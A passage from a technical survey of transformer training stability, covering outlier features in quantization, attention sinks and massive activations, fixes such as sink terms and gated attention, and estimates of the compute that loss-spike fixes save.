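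To replace this function, the paper adds a learned factor for each dimension just before RMSNorm. The factor can make a dimension large for the normalization step while the hidden state stays moderate. With this change, the persistent outlier dimension disappeared, and the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988. This may explain why zeroing outlier features can ruin a model that has learned to use them for scaling its activations, while a model that has had other means of scaling from the start does well without them.

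### Which methods still depend on finding outlier dimensions

The threshold of 6 is specific to LLM.int8(), but several later methods depend on the broader finding that the largest activation values occur in the same few dimensions from token to token.

| Method | What it does | Does it have to locate outlier dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | Multiplies outlier columns in 16 bits | Yes, for every input |
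| SmoothQuant | Shifts range from activations to weights | Yes, it needs the typical size of each dimension |
| QuaRot | Spreads outliers with a random rotation | No |
| SpinQuant | Spreads outliers with a learned rotation | Not explicitly |
| Outlier-safe pre-training | Prevents outliers from forming | No, though kurtosis shows whether it worked |
| Hot-Channel Patch | Corrects rounding error in outlier dimensions | Yes, periodically during training |

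Dong and colleagues developed Hot-Channel Patch and trained models in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. NVFP4 gives each small block of numbers its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only for the other values in its block. Even so, 4-bit training usually ends with a slightly higher loss than BF16 training.

Tracking outliers throughout training, rather than only in the finished model, showed that the large values moved from one dimension to another during roughly the first 5,000 steps. Later they settled in a small, fixed set of dimensions, which the paper calls hot channels. A program can therefore identify the hot channels occasionally and reuse the list between checks.

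For each hot channel, the program computes the remainder discarded by rounding and adds its effect back into the matrix product. This patch resembles LLM.int8()'s decomposition, but it corrects the rounding error in the outlier columns, whereas LLM.int8() avoids rounding them. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 60 billion tokens, the patch and higher precision for a few sensitive operations together reduced the gap in loss between 4-bit and BF16 training from 0.94% to 0.58%. The whole improvement therefore can't be attributed to the patch alone.

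*Bit-by-Bit* (2026), a method for training low-bit models, also finds outlier channels and splits them. For example, splitting a channel with a value of 60 into two channels of 30 each halves the largest value without changing the sum. Four years after LLM.int8(), researchers are still developing methods that start by finding the largest dimensions, along with rotations and training recipes that make this search unnecessary.

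## Attention sinks and massive activations

Unlike outlier features, which are large at most tokens, massive activations are extreme values that language models produce at only a few tokens, usually including the first. Many attention heads put most of their attention on these same tokens. A token that receives this attention even though its content is unhelpful is called an attention sink. Sinks became well known in 2023, when researchers found that discarding the first few tokens of a long text could ruin a model's output.

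### Why dropping the first tokens ruins the output

A chatbot that runs for days can't store the keys and values of every earlier token. The obvious solution is window attention, which keeps only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this on several open models in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. It worked until the text outgrew the cache and the program discarded the first tokens, when perplexity rose sharply. This is surprising, because the opening words of a book should hardly matter for predicting a word tens of thousands of tokens later.

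The team then inspected Llama-2-7B's attention and found that every head after the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. Their fix, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens alongside those of recent tokens. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
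| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the book's real opening, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their meaning.

StreamingLLM also numbers tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 and the model is processing token 9, it numbers these eight tokens from 0 to 7. Position numbers therefore never exceed what the cache size allows.

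The damage from window attention varied a lot between models. Without the first tokens, perplexity was 17.90 instead of 12.12 for Falcon-7B, and 3,359.95 for Llama-2-7B. Restoring one token lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 11.88, and restoring four lowered it to 9.59. Xiao and colleagues think these models need several initial tokens because their training texts didn't all start with the same one.

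StreamingLLM kept perplexity stable on texts of more than 4 million tokens and was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as recomputing the whole window for every new token. In a continuous stream of easy science questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.37% correctly with StreamingLLM, compared with 0.12% under window attention. StreamingLLM lets a model keep generating text, but the model still can't use anything that has left its cache.

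### How a sink switches a head off

Because softmax weights add up to one, an attention head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute. For example, when no phrase is repeating, the model still adds the output of a head that continues repeated phrases to the hidden state. Xiao and colleagues argue that the model learns in training to direct this surplus attention to a token where it does little harm.

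Suppose a head can attend to a sink and two ordinary tokens, A and B. For simplicity, each value vector has one entry, which is 0.01 for the sink, 4 for A and −1 for B.

| Situation | Logits (sink, A, B) | Weights (sink, A, B) | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to add | 8, 1, 0 | 0.9988, 0.0009, 0.0003 | 0.013 |
| A matches the query | 8, 12, 0 | 0.018, 0.982, 0.000 | 3.93 |
| Nothing to add, sink discarded | –, 1, 0 | –, 0.731, 0.269 | 2.66 |

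In the first case, almost all the attention goes to a token with a value near zero, so the head is effectively off. A strong match can still draw attention away from the sink and turn the head on. The last row shows why window attention fails. When the program discards the sink, the softmax redistributes its weight over the remaining tokens, and a head that should contribute nothing adds 2.66. If this happens in most heads, the hidden state fills with irrelevant information.

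The first token is a convenient sink because every other token can attend to it, whereas only later tokens can attend to one in the middle of a text.

Experiments provide good evidence that the sum-to-one rule encourages sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) took a one-billion-parameter model and replaced its softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately. The sink measure fell from 45.11% to 2.46%. Normalizing the sigmoid weights brought the sinks back, so the normalization matters more than the exponential function.

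*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple task in which the model must respond to a trigger token. A one-layer softmax model can achieve a low loss only by forming a strong sink at every non-trigger position. In an experiment, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token at those positions. An otherwise identical model with ReLU attention, which can set every weight to zero, solved the task about as well without a sink. The proof covers only this kind of task, but the task captures the main difficulty of a head that is useful only occasionally.

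### Massive activations

Sinks usually coincide with extreme values in the hidden state. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B with about 40,000 values, only four qualified. Their magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. In LLaMA2-70B, some massive activations exceeded 15,000.

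LLaMA2-7B's massive activations occurred in only two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and remained almost constant until layer 30. Other models also had massive activations at common words such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations are different from the outlier features that LLM.int8() handles separately. Sun and colleagues applied a version of the earlier definition and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in a dimension with massive activations.

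To test whether the model needed these values, the team changed them only in the layer where they first appeared and ran the rest of the model normally. The accuracy column shows the average over five benchmarks.

| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

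Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect. Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts (last row) removes any information it carried about the current text, but the model performed just as well. These values therefore act as constants, known as biases.

The team also found that the sinks in LLaMA2-7B added nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. A sink can therefore provide a fixed default output as well as switch a head off.

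If models need such a constant, giving them one directly should make massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding a learned key and value to each head of a GPT-2 model. Massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as a standard one. Adding a sink token to the start of each text didn't remove massive activations. The result is persuasive, but the team only had the resources to test a small model.

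### *Quantizable Transformers* and the cost of doing nothing

In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort had already connected idle heads with extreme activations. They wanted models that could be quantized to 8 bits without special treatment. In the output of two late feed-forward layers of BERT, they recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of these outliers occurred at separator tokens, periods and commas, so they resemble massive activations more than outlier features.

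The outliers occurred in only a few dimensions, and the researchers examined the attention head associated with the worst one. The head put almost all its attention on separator tokens and punctuation, whose value vectors were small, so the head's output was close to zero. They found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, where the attention went to uninformative patches such as the background.

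They propose that outliers develop in four steps:

1. A head that should leave a token unchanged learns to attend to uninformative tokens with small values.
2. To put nearly all the weight on those tokens, the softmax needs a large gap between their logits and the rest.
3. Normalization shrinks large activations before they reach the attention layer, so the preceding feed-forward layer has to produce extreme values to create that gap.
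4. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the gradient keeps pushing for a larger gap throughout training.

The gap between a sink's logit and the other logits can grow indefinitely because moving the sink's attention weight closer to 100% always requires a larger gap. If 1,000 other tokens have logits of 0, a sink needs a logit of about 13.8 to get 99.9% of the weight and about 20.7 to get 99.9999%.

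Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways to let a head do nothing without a large gap. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})+\gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each token gets less than 0.008, so all the weights become zero and the head adds nothing. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, so they stop pushing the gap to grow.

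Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small learned layer computes from the token's hidden state. A gate near zero makes the output close to zero regardless of the head's attention weights. In BERT, the gates added less than 0.009% to the model's size.

The researchers trained three small models with each method. The table gives perplexity for BERT and OPT, and accuracy for the vision transformer (ViT).

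| Model | Attention | Before quantization | Largest activation | In 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| ViT | Standard | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
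| ViT | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| ViT | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

These results support the hypothesis fairly well. In a more specific test on BERT, allowing attention weights of exactly zero nearly eliminated the outliers, while allowing weights of exactly one made little difference. The hypothesis predicts this, because an idle head needs to ignore tokens completely.

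The exception is clipped softmax in OPT, which made 8-bit performance worse. The largest activation fell, but excess kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728, so the maximum alone was misleading. The paper does not explain why this happened. Gating was also less effective in a larger, 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. It reduced 8-bit perplexity from about 990 to 30, still well above the unquantized model's 12.21. This was the largest model tested, so it remained unclear whether the method would work at modern sizes.

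### Tracing massive activations to a single layer

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and each attention layer applies the same matrix to it in every text. This steers different first tokens toward a common direction. In the models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Periods and line breaks are in a similar situation because they attend mostly to themselves in early heads.

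One or two early feed-forward layers then amplify that direction. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layer 2, the same layer that Sun and colleagues had identified. SwiGLU multiplies two quantities computed from the same input, so the output can grow with the square of the input. For a dimension $k$ with massive activations, the output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(\mathbf{s}^\top\mathbf{h})^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the normalized hidden state, $\mathbf{s}$ is the common direction, and $\lambda$ is a very large number set by the weights. Doubling a token's alignment with $\mathbf{s}$ quadruples the output. The affected dimensions share almost the same $\mathbf{s}$, so they become large together.

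The model adds this output to the hidden state, where it persists until a late layer adds values of similar size and opposite sign. Until then, RMSNorm turns the token's hidden state into nearly the same vector in every text. Suppose a hidden state with 4,096 entries has massive activations of 2,600 and −1,500, and all the other entries are about 0.2. Normalization without learned gains gives about 55, −32 and 0.004. Almost all the information about the original token has disappeared, so its key is nearly constant, and a head can easily learn queries that match it.

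Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced the origin of massive activations to one layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7. They found that the feed-forward network does most of the amplification, but the learned gains of the normalization step before it also contribute, because the largest gains coincide with dimensions where the first token is already strong.

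Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger further, to one dimension of the input to such a feed-forward network. When this dimension's value is large enough, or small enough in some models, the network's output contains massive activations. The dimension's position is fixed for each model.

But this mechanism isn't universal. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sinks in GPT-2-style models to a learned constant added to the queries, the way the first feed-forward layer transforms the position encoding, and the structure of the key weights. Architectures that lack any one of these parts still form sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* replaced the SwiGLU networks in a 7-billion-parameter model with a single linear layer or with extra attention, which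 reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to less than 700 but made the sinks stronger. Training seems to produce sinks with whatever components are available.

### Sinks without massive activations

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations, rather than the softmax, cause attention sinks. Two other studies show that this can't be true in general.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added gates at different points in the attention layer. Gating the value vectors before the head averaged them reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 125. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 29.7%, so the team overstates its result when it says this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token. But 29.7% is still a strong sink, since an even split across 4,096 tokens would give each token about 0.02%.

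An average of 125 is also high enough that some massive activations may have survived. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* separates attention sinks from massive activations more clearly by changing the normalization in its 7-billion-parameter model. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that put much of their attention on the first token.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
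|---|---|---|---|
| Before each half-layer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each half-layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each half-layer, with QK-norm in place of the step before it | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The third design had almost as many sinks as the standard design, although its largest activation was about 40 times smaller. Larger activations don't necessarily strengthen sinks either. Training the standard design without weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%.

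Most plausibly, massive activations help create sinks in models with standard normalization, including the Qwen models that Shi and colleagues studied, while other architectures form sinks in other ways. The need for an idle state probably comes first, and massive activations are a common way to meet it.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that removing sinks completely harms a model. Their method, WeMask, zeroes the dimensions of the first token that have the largest normalization gains, just before each later attention layer. Zeroing 10% of the dimensions in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B raised its average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91, but zeroing all of them cut it to 37.89. Zeroing them all is a severe test because the model had learned to rely on the first token. When they fine-tuned the model with all those dimensions already zeroed, the average was 62.24, so most of the harm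 came from the sudden change.

### Learned sink terms

In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's attention weights can add up to less than one. This is equivalent to adding an invisible token, with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zero, where heads can put surplus attention.

Xiao and colleagues compared this idea with a learned sink token at the start of every training text. They trained three models with 160 million parameters each and measured perplexity with different tokens in a 1,024-token cache.

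| Model | No initial tokens | 1 initial token | 4 initial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the learned token needed only that token, while the model with the added 1 still depended on several real tokens. This may be partly because the added 1 acts as a fixed logit of 0. If 1,024 ordinary tokens have logits of −5, their exponentials sum to about 6.9, so the added 1 absorbs only 13% of the attention. A head would have to push every ordinary logit much lower to become idle.

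OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned number $s$ for each head instead of a fixed logit. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ becomes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{s}+\sum_{k} e^{z_{ik}}}$$

As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the program computes a probability for the sink and then discards it without rescaling the other weights. With $s = 8$ in the earlier example, the idle head would output about 0.003. Since $s$ is a model parameter, it also can't drop out of the cache. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same kind of term and calls it the most parameter-efficient form of learned attention bias.

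The evidence that sink terms stabilize training is thin. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) says that gpt-oss's sink term reportedly improved its stability, but gives no figures. There is better evidence that sink terms reduce sinks. In *Softpick* (2025), the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 was 34.89% with an ordinary softmax, 16.36% with 1 added to the denominator, and 8.78% with a term like the one in gpt-oss.

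*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, particularly in its middle layers. The paper suggests that this is because the sink term has no value vector. The term can switch a head off but can't provide a constant output, so the model may continue to use the first token for that. This fits the GPT-2 experiment in which giving each head a learned key and value eliminated massive activations. But nobody has yet shown that adding a value vector to gpt-oss would remove its sinks.

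### Gated attention at scale

Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, revived gating in much larger experiments. They compared more than 30 variants, mainly on MoE models with 15 billion parameters and on dense models with 1.7 billion. The best one multiplies each head's output $Y$ entry by entry with sigmoid gates computed from the current token's hidden state $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

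In the earlier example, a head without a sink produced an unwanted output of 2.66. A gate of 0.01 would reduce this to 0.027, so the head would no longer need a sink to be idle.

With this gate, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. The size of the effect depends on what the gate is computed from. A learned gate that was the same for every input left 36.4% of the attention on the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* confirmed this dependence in its 7-billion-parameter model, where gates based only on a token's position or original embedding preserved strong sinks. Gates computed from the current hidden state eliminated the sinks if each head or each dimension had its own gate.

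Gating the values leaves a sink because a value gate can't switch a head off for one token and leave it on for the next. The gate depends on the token that receives attention, so it has the same effect on every later token that attends to it. A gate on the head's output depends on the token doing the attending, so it can switch the head off for individual tokens.

The gains in model quality were substantial for such a small change. The table compares MoE models trained on 400 billion tokens.

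| Model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84 | 52.54 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| One gate per output entry | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |

The drop in perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 corresponds to a drop of about 0.045 in loss. The gates increased running time by less than 2%. The comparison with extra experts makes it unlikely that the added parameters explain the improvement.

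Removing the sinks accounts for only part of the improvement in perplexity. When the team restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, the gates could no longer switch a head off, and the first token kept 45.1% of the attention. Perplexity still fell to 5.900, which was almost half of the full improvement. The team attributes this part to the gate's nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value matrix and the attention layer's output matrix combine into a single linear transformation, which limits what each head can compute.

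Gating also made training more stable. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, it nearly eliminated loss spikes. In a deeper model of the same size, trained on a trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.008, the standard version diverged, while the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.078. At a rate of 0.0053, the standard version reached 7.363 and the gated version 7.101. Most of the improvement in perplexity therefore came from the gate, and only a little from the higher learning rate.

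Qiu and colleagues suggest that gating improves stability by making activations smaller, which reduces rounding errors in BF16. In another of their experiments, normalizing the output of each half-layer also let a standard model train at the higher rate. This fits their explanation because normalization keeps large values out of the hidden state, but it could help for other reasons. A comparison at higher precision, like the one that tested the rounding explanation for output logits, would be stronger evidence.

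The benefit was largest on long texts. The team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models further on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended their context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts the position encoding. The table gives scores on RULER, a long-context benchmark.

| Text length | Standard | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000, before the extension | 79.50 | 79.77 |
| 32,000, after the extension | 37.94 | 72.88 |
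| 64,000, after the extension | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000, after the extension | 31.65 | 58.82 |

The two models were almost equal before the extension, so sinks did little harm at lengths the models had trained on. The team tentatively suggests that the standard model's sinks depend on a finely adjusted pattern of logits, which the new position encoding disturbs, while the gates do not. The team acknowledges that it has no rigorous theory of how sinks affect performance on longer texts.

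## How much capability these fixes unlocked

A fix can rescue a training run but add little capability, because engineers often have another way to finish the run. How much a fix matters depends on what it improves and what developers would have done without it.

### Four kinds of gain

| Gain | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A run finishes instead of failing | Runs with and without the fix at the same settings | An 8-billion-parameter vision transformer diverged without QK-norm |
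| Less compute lost to restarts | Discarded training steps | The largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks |
| Lower loss for the same compute | The best loss of each version | Gated attention cut perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 |
| Cheaper or longer use of a finished model | Memory, speed or usable text length | LLM.int8() roughly halved the memory BLOOM-176B needs |

These gains are of different kinds and don't add up to a single number. Halving the memory a model needs lets more people run it but doesn't improve its answers. When a fix lets a training run finish, the gain is how much better the finished model is than the one the team would have trained instead, which may be almost as good.

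Lower loss for the same compute is the easiest gain to define. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute $C$ to reach some loss and a new method needs only $C/f(C)$ to reach the same loss, the gain is $f(C)$. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. The gain can change with $C$, so a method may help little in a small run but a lot in a large one.

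The measured gain also depends heavily on the baseline. The model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss with 51.3% of the training tokens, a 1.95x gain in token efficiency. It has more parameters than OLMo-3-7B, so counting only tokens overstates the gain, and the reported gain in compute efficiency is 1.74x. The model also came close to the loss of an ordinary model with the same 8.9 billion parameters while using 85% of the compute, a gain of at most about 1.18x. These gains came from a new architecture and training objective, but they are a useful comparison for stability fixes, which developers rarely test this carefully.

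*Motif 3* reports a smaller gain from its attention design. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the design reached a loss of 3.2 with 9.2% fewer tokens than multi-head latent attention. The comparison covers the whole design, so it can't show how much the gate on the attention output contributed.

### Why a wider range of learning rates isn't a better model

Many experiments on QK-norm, z-loss and centering report sensitivity across a wide range of learning rates, but a released model is trained with only one schedule. Developers can test whether a fix produces a better model by tuning the learning rate separately with and without it, then comparing the best loss from each.

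Most of the pure stability fixes do little by this test. Centering the output embeddings made models much less sensitive to the learning rate but barely changed their best loss. QK-norm made no visible difference at learning rates where models could train without it. Gated attention passes the test, though much of its benefit seems to come from the extra nonlinearity. Marin's z-loss may be another exception, but that experiment didn't retune the learning rate.

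The losses should come from text the model hasn't trained on, because training loss can fall without validation loss improving. When *K2-Horizon* halved the batch size of small test models, the final training loss at one width fell by 5.1% while the validation loss rose by 0.1%.

A wider range of usable learning rates leads to a better model when the original model fails at the best rate. In Anson and Aitchison's short runs, higher rates gave much better results, but their model with latent attention couldn't be trained at those rates without some control on its logits.

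It also helps when developers can't afford to tune the full-size model. For K2-Horizon, the team ran sweeps on small models and found that the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-1/2}$$

A model with four times as many active parameters should therefore use half the learning rate. But such sweeps are noisy. In small MoE models with 4 to 128 experts, the best rate varied between about 0.003 and 0.01 with no clear trend. For the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, *K2-V2* describes choosing a rate of 0.00015 based on similar runs, such as Llama 3 70B, and checking it against small-scale results.

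If an extrapolated learning rate is three times too high, a model that trains stably over a wide range of rates may end up slightly worse, while one with a narrow range may diverge. QK-norm and z-loss widen this range, which reduces the harm from a badly chosen rate. Comparing the best loss with and without these fixes leaves out this benefit, because it only covers the case where developers have already found the best rate.

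### Which open models use the fixes

Most of the recent open models whose developers describe their training in detail use at least one of these fixes. A model with an empty cell in the table may still use that fix, because developers don't describe every part of their recipes.

| Model | Attention logits | Output logits | Activations | Idle attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, both models | QK-norm | | SwiGLU clamp | Sink term |
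| Kimi K2 | QK-Clip | | | |
| *Motif 3* | QK-Clip, adapted for shared keys | | Smaller residual scale | Output gate |
| *NCP-ArchPreview* | Layer-wise QK-norm | | | |
| Marin | | z-loss | | |
| gpt-oss | | | SwiGLU clamp | Sink term |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | | | | Sink term |
| Qwen3-Next | | | | Output gate |
| *K2-Horizon*, 36B MoE | | | Grouped RMSNorm | Output gate |
| *K2-Horizon*, 3.7B, 7B and 32B | | | Grouped RMSNorm | |

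No fix appears in every model, partly because one fix can replace another. DeepSeek trained most of its weights with Muon, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, but didn't need QK-Clip because it could normalize the attention keys instead. DeepSeek's attention design uses the compressed entry for a group of tokens directly as their key, so normalizing it doesn't require the extra work that ruled out QK-norm for Kimi K2.

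Some developers also adopt a fix for reasons other than stability. The gate in the 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model uses the softplus function instead of the usual sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

With $\beta = \log 2$, the softplus gate equals 1 when its input is zero, so the attention layer starts training as if it had no gate. A sigmoid gate would start at 0.5 and halve the output. The softplus gate can also exceed 1 and amplify the output. The team chose this gate to make attention more expressive, so any improvement may not come from better stability.

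Adoption is weak evidence of a large benefit, because a fix that takes 1% of the compute and might save a run worth millions of dollars is sensible even if it usually does nothing. Some large models have succeeded without the common fixes. K2-V2 trained on about 12 trillion tokens, and the description of its architecture doesn't include QK-norm. The largest K2-Horizon model used ordinary RMSNorm instead of the grouped version.

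### How much compute do loss spikes waste?

The K2-Horizon team reported 40 rollbacks for its largest model. The deepest rollbacks in the two phases of pre-training discarded 4,217 and 3,761 steps, respectively. By the team's definition, the other 38 each discarded more than 250 steps.

The final training history has 450,000 steps. If each of the other 38 rollbacks discarded only 251 steps, the total loss is

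$$4{,}217 + 3{,}761 + 38 \times 251 = 17{,}516 \text{ steps}$$

or 3.9% of the final history. This is a minimum for the rollbacks. The real figure is probably higher, since three rollbacks that the team describes discarded roughly 500, 2,500 and 3,500 steps, although these may have been unusually bad cases. The table therefore also includes averages of 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

If a better fix had reduced rollbacks to 1.2 per 100,000 steps, the highest rate among the four K2-Horizon models that the team considers stable, the largest model would have needed about 5 rollbacks instead of 40. The last column assumes that the average depth stays the same.

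| Average depth of the other 38 rollbacks | Discarded steps | Share of the final history | Total compute saved by the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 steps | 17,516 | 3.9% | 3% |
| 1,000 steps | 45,978 | 10.2% | 8% |
| 2,000 steps | 83,978 | 18.7% | 14% |

In the middle case, the fix would save about 40,000 steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, counting only the active parameters in an MoE model. With 23.6 billion active parameters and 33.6 million tokens per step, each step takes about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, so the fix would save about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is around seven times the compute used to pre-train the 0.9-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model.

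This estimate leaves out short restarts, idle hardware and engineers' time, all of which would add to the losses from spikes. On the other hand, five of the 40 rollbacks didn't follow a spike, and no known fix guarantees the lower rollback rate. A saving of 3% to 14% is therefore plausible for an unusually unstable run, but a stable run would save much less. The 3.7-billion-parameter model had a single rollback, which discarded 453 of 1.1 million steps.

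The estimate also indicates how much overhead a fix can add before it outweighs the savings. Running DeepSeek's anticipatory routing all the time would add about 20% overhead, more than the fix saves in any row of the table, so it makes sense that DeepSeek switches it on only after a spike.

### What studies of algorithmic progress leave out

A few percent of compute is tiny compared with the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues, several of them at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why such estimates can't show the effect of a particular fix. Researchers usually start from a simple model,

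$$C = A \cdot T$$

where $C$ is an index of capability, $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. They measure $C$ and $T$ and attribute the rest to $A$. If capability rises eightfold while compute doubles, $A$ must have quadrupled. QK-norm's contribution would be somewhere in that factor of four, along with better data, better architectures and errors in the measurement.

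Gundlach and colleagues tried to divide the total gain among individual innovations. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Newer forms of normalization and better optimizers each reduced that compute by less than a factor of 2, and activation functions and position encodings reduced it by smaller factors.

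They then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and arrived at a total gain of 3,360.

| Source of progress | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers replacing LSTMs, an older type of network | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The total of 3,360 is very uncertain, since changing the estimated difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers by 25% in either direction can put it anywhere between 485 and about 36,000. But the transformer accounts for most of the measured progress throughout that range.

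This breakdown hardly covers stability fixes. The closest match is normalization, but the comparison is between an older design that applies LayerNorm after each half-layer and a newer one that applies RMSNorm before it. The experiments didn't test QK-norm, QK-Clip or z-loss. Every version clips gradients at the same threshold, so the experiments can't measure the value of clipping.

The researchers did not test QK-norm, but if they had, they would probably have found a gain close to 1. Their models were small, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight candidates at each of eleven model sizes. This is the right way to compare model quality, but it doesn't measure the benefit of a wider range of safe learning rates.

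Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of optimizers shows how measuring efficiency gains can miss differences in stability. Transformers trained with plain stochastic gradient descent improved with scale at nearly the same rate as those trained with AdamW. But they were noticeably less stable, and the team found it almost impossible to scale them up with batches larger than 128. The team acknowledges this problem, noting that some changes with modest efficiency gains make training substantially more reliable.

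The compute-equivalent gain is also undefined when the run without the fix diverges. If a model without QK-norm diverges at a given size and learning rate, no amount of extra compute at those settings will bring it to the target loss. If developers can lower the learning rate, the model may train normally and the gain may fall to about 1. Both results are correct, but the first applies when the learning rate is fixed and the second when it can be lowered.

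The factor of 352 for transformers also assumes that a transformer can train successfully at the scale of 2023. If the largest ones would have failed without some way to control their logits or gradients, much of that gain depended on the fix, but the fix shouldn't get full credit because the gain depended on the transformer too. Improvements also overlap in the experiments, where multiplying the individual gains of the tested components predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but together they gave only 7.9 times.

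### Could developers have managed without the fixes?

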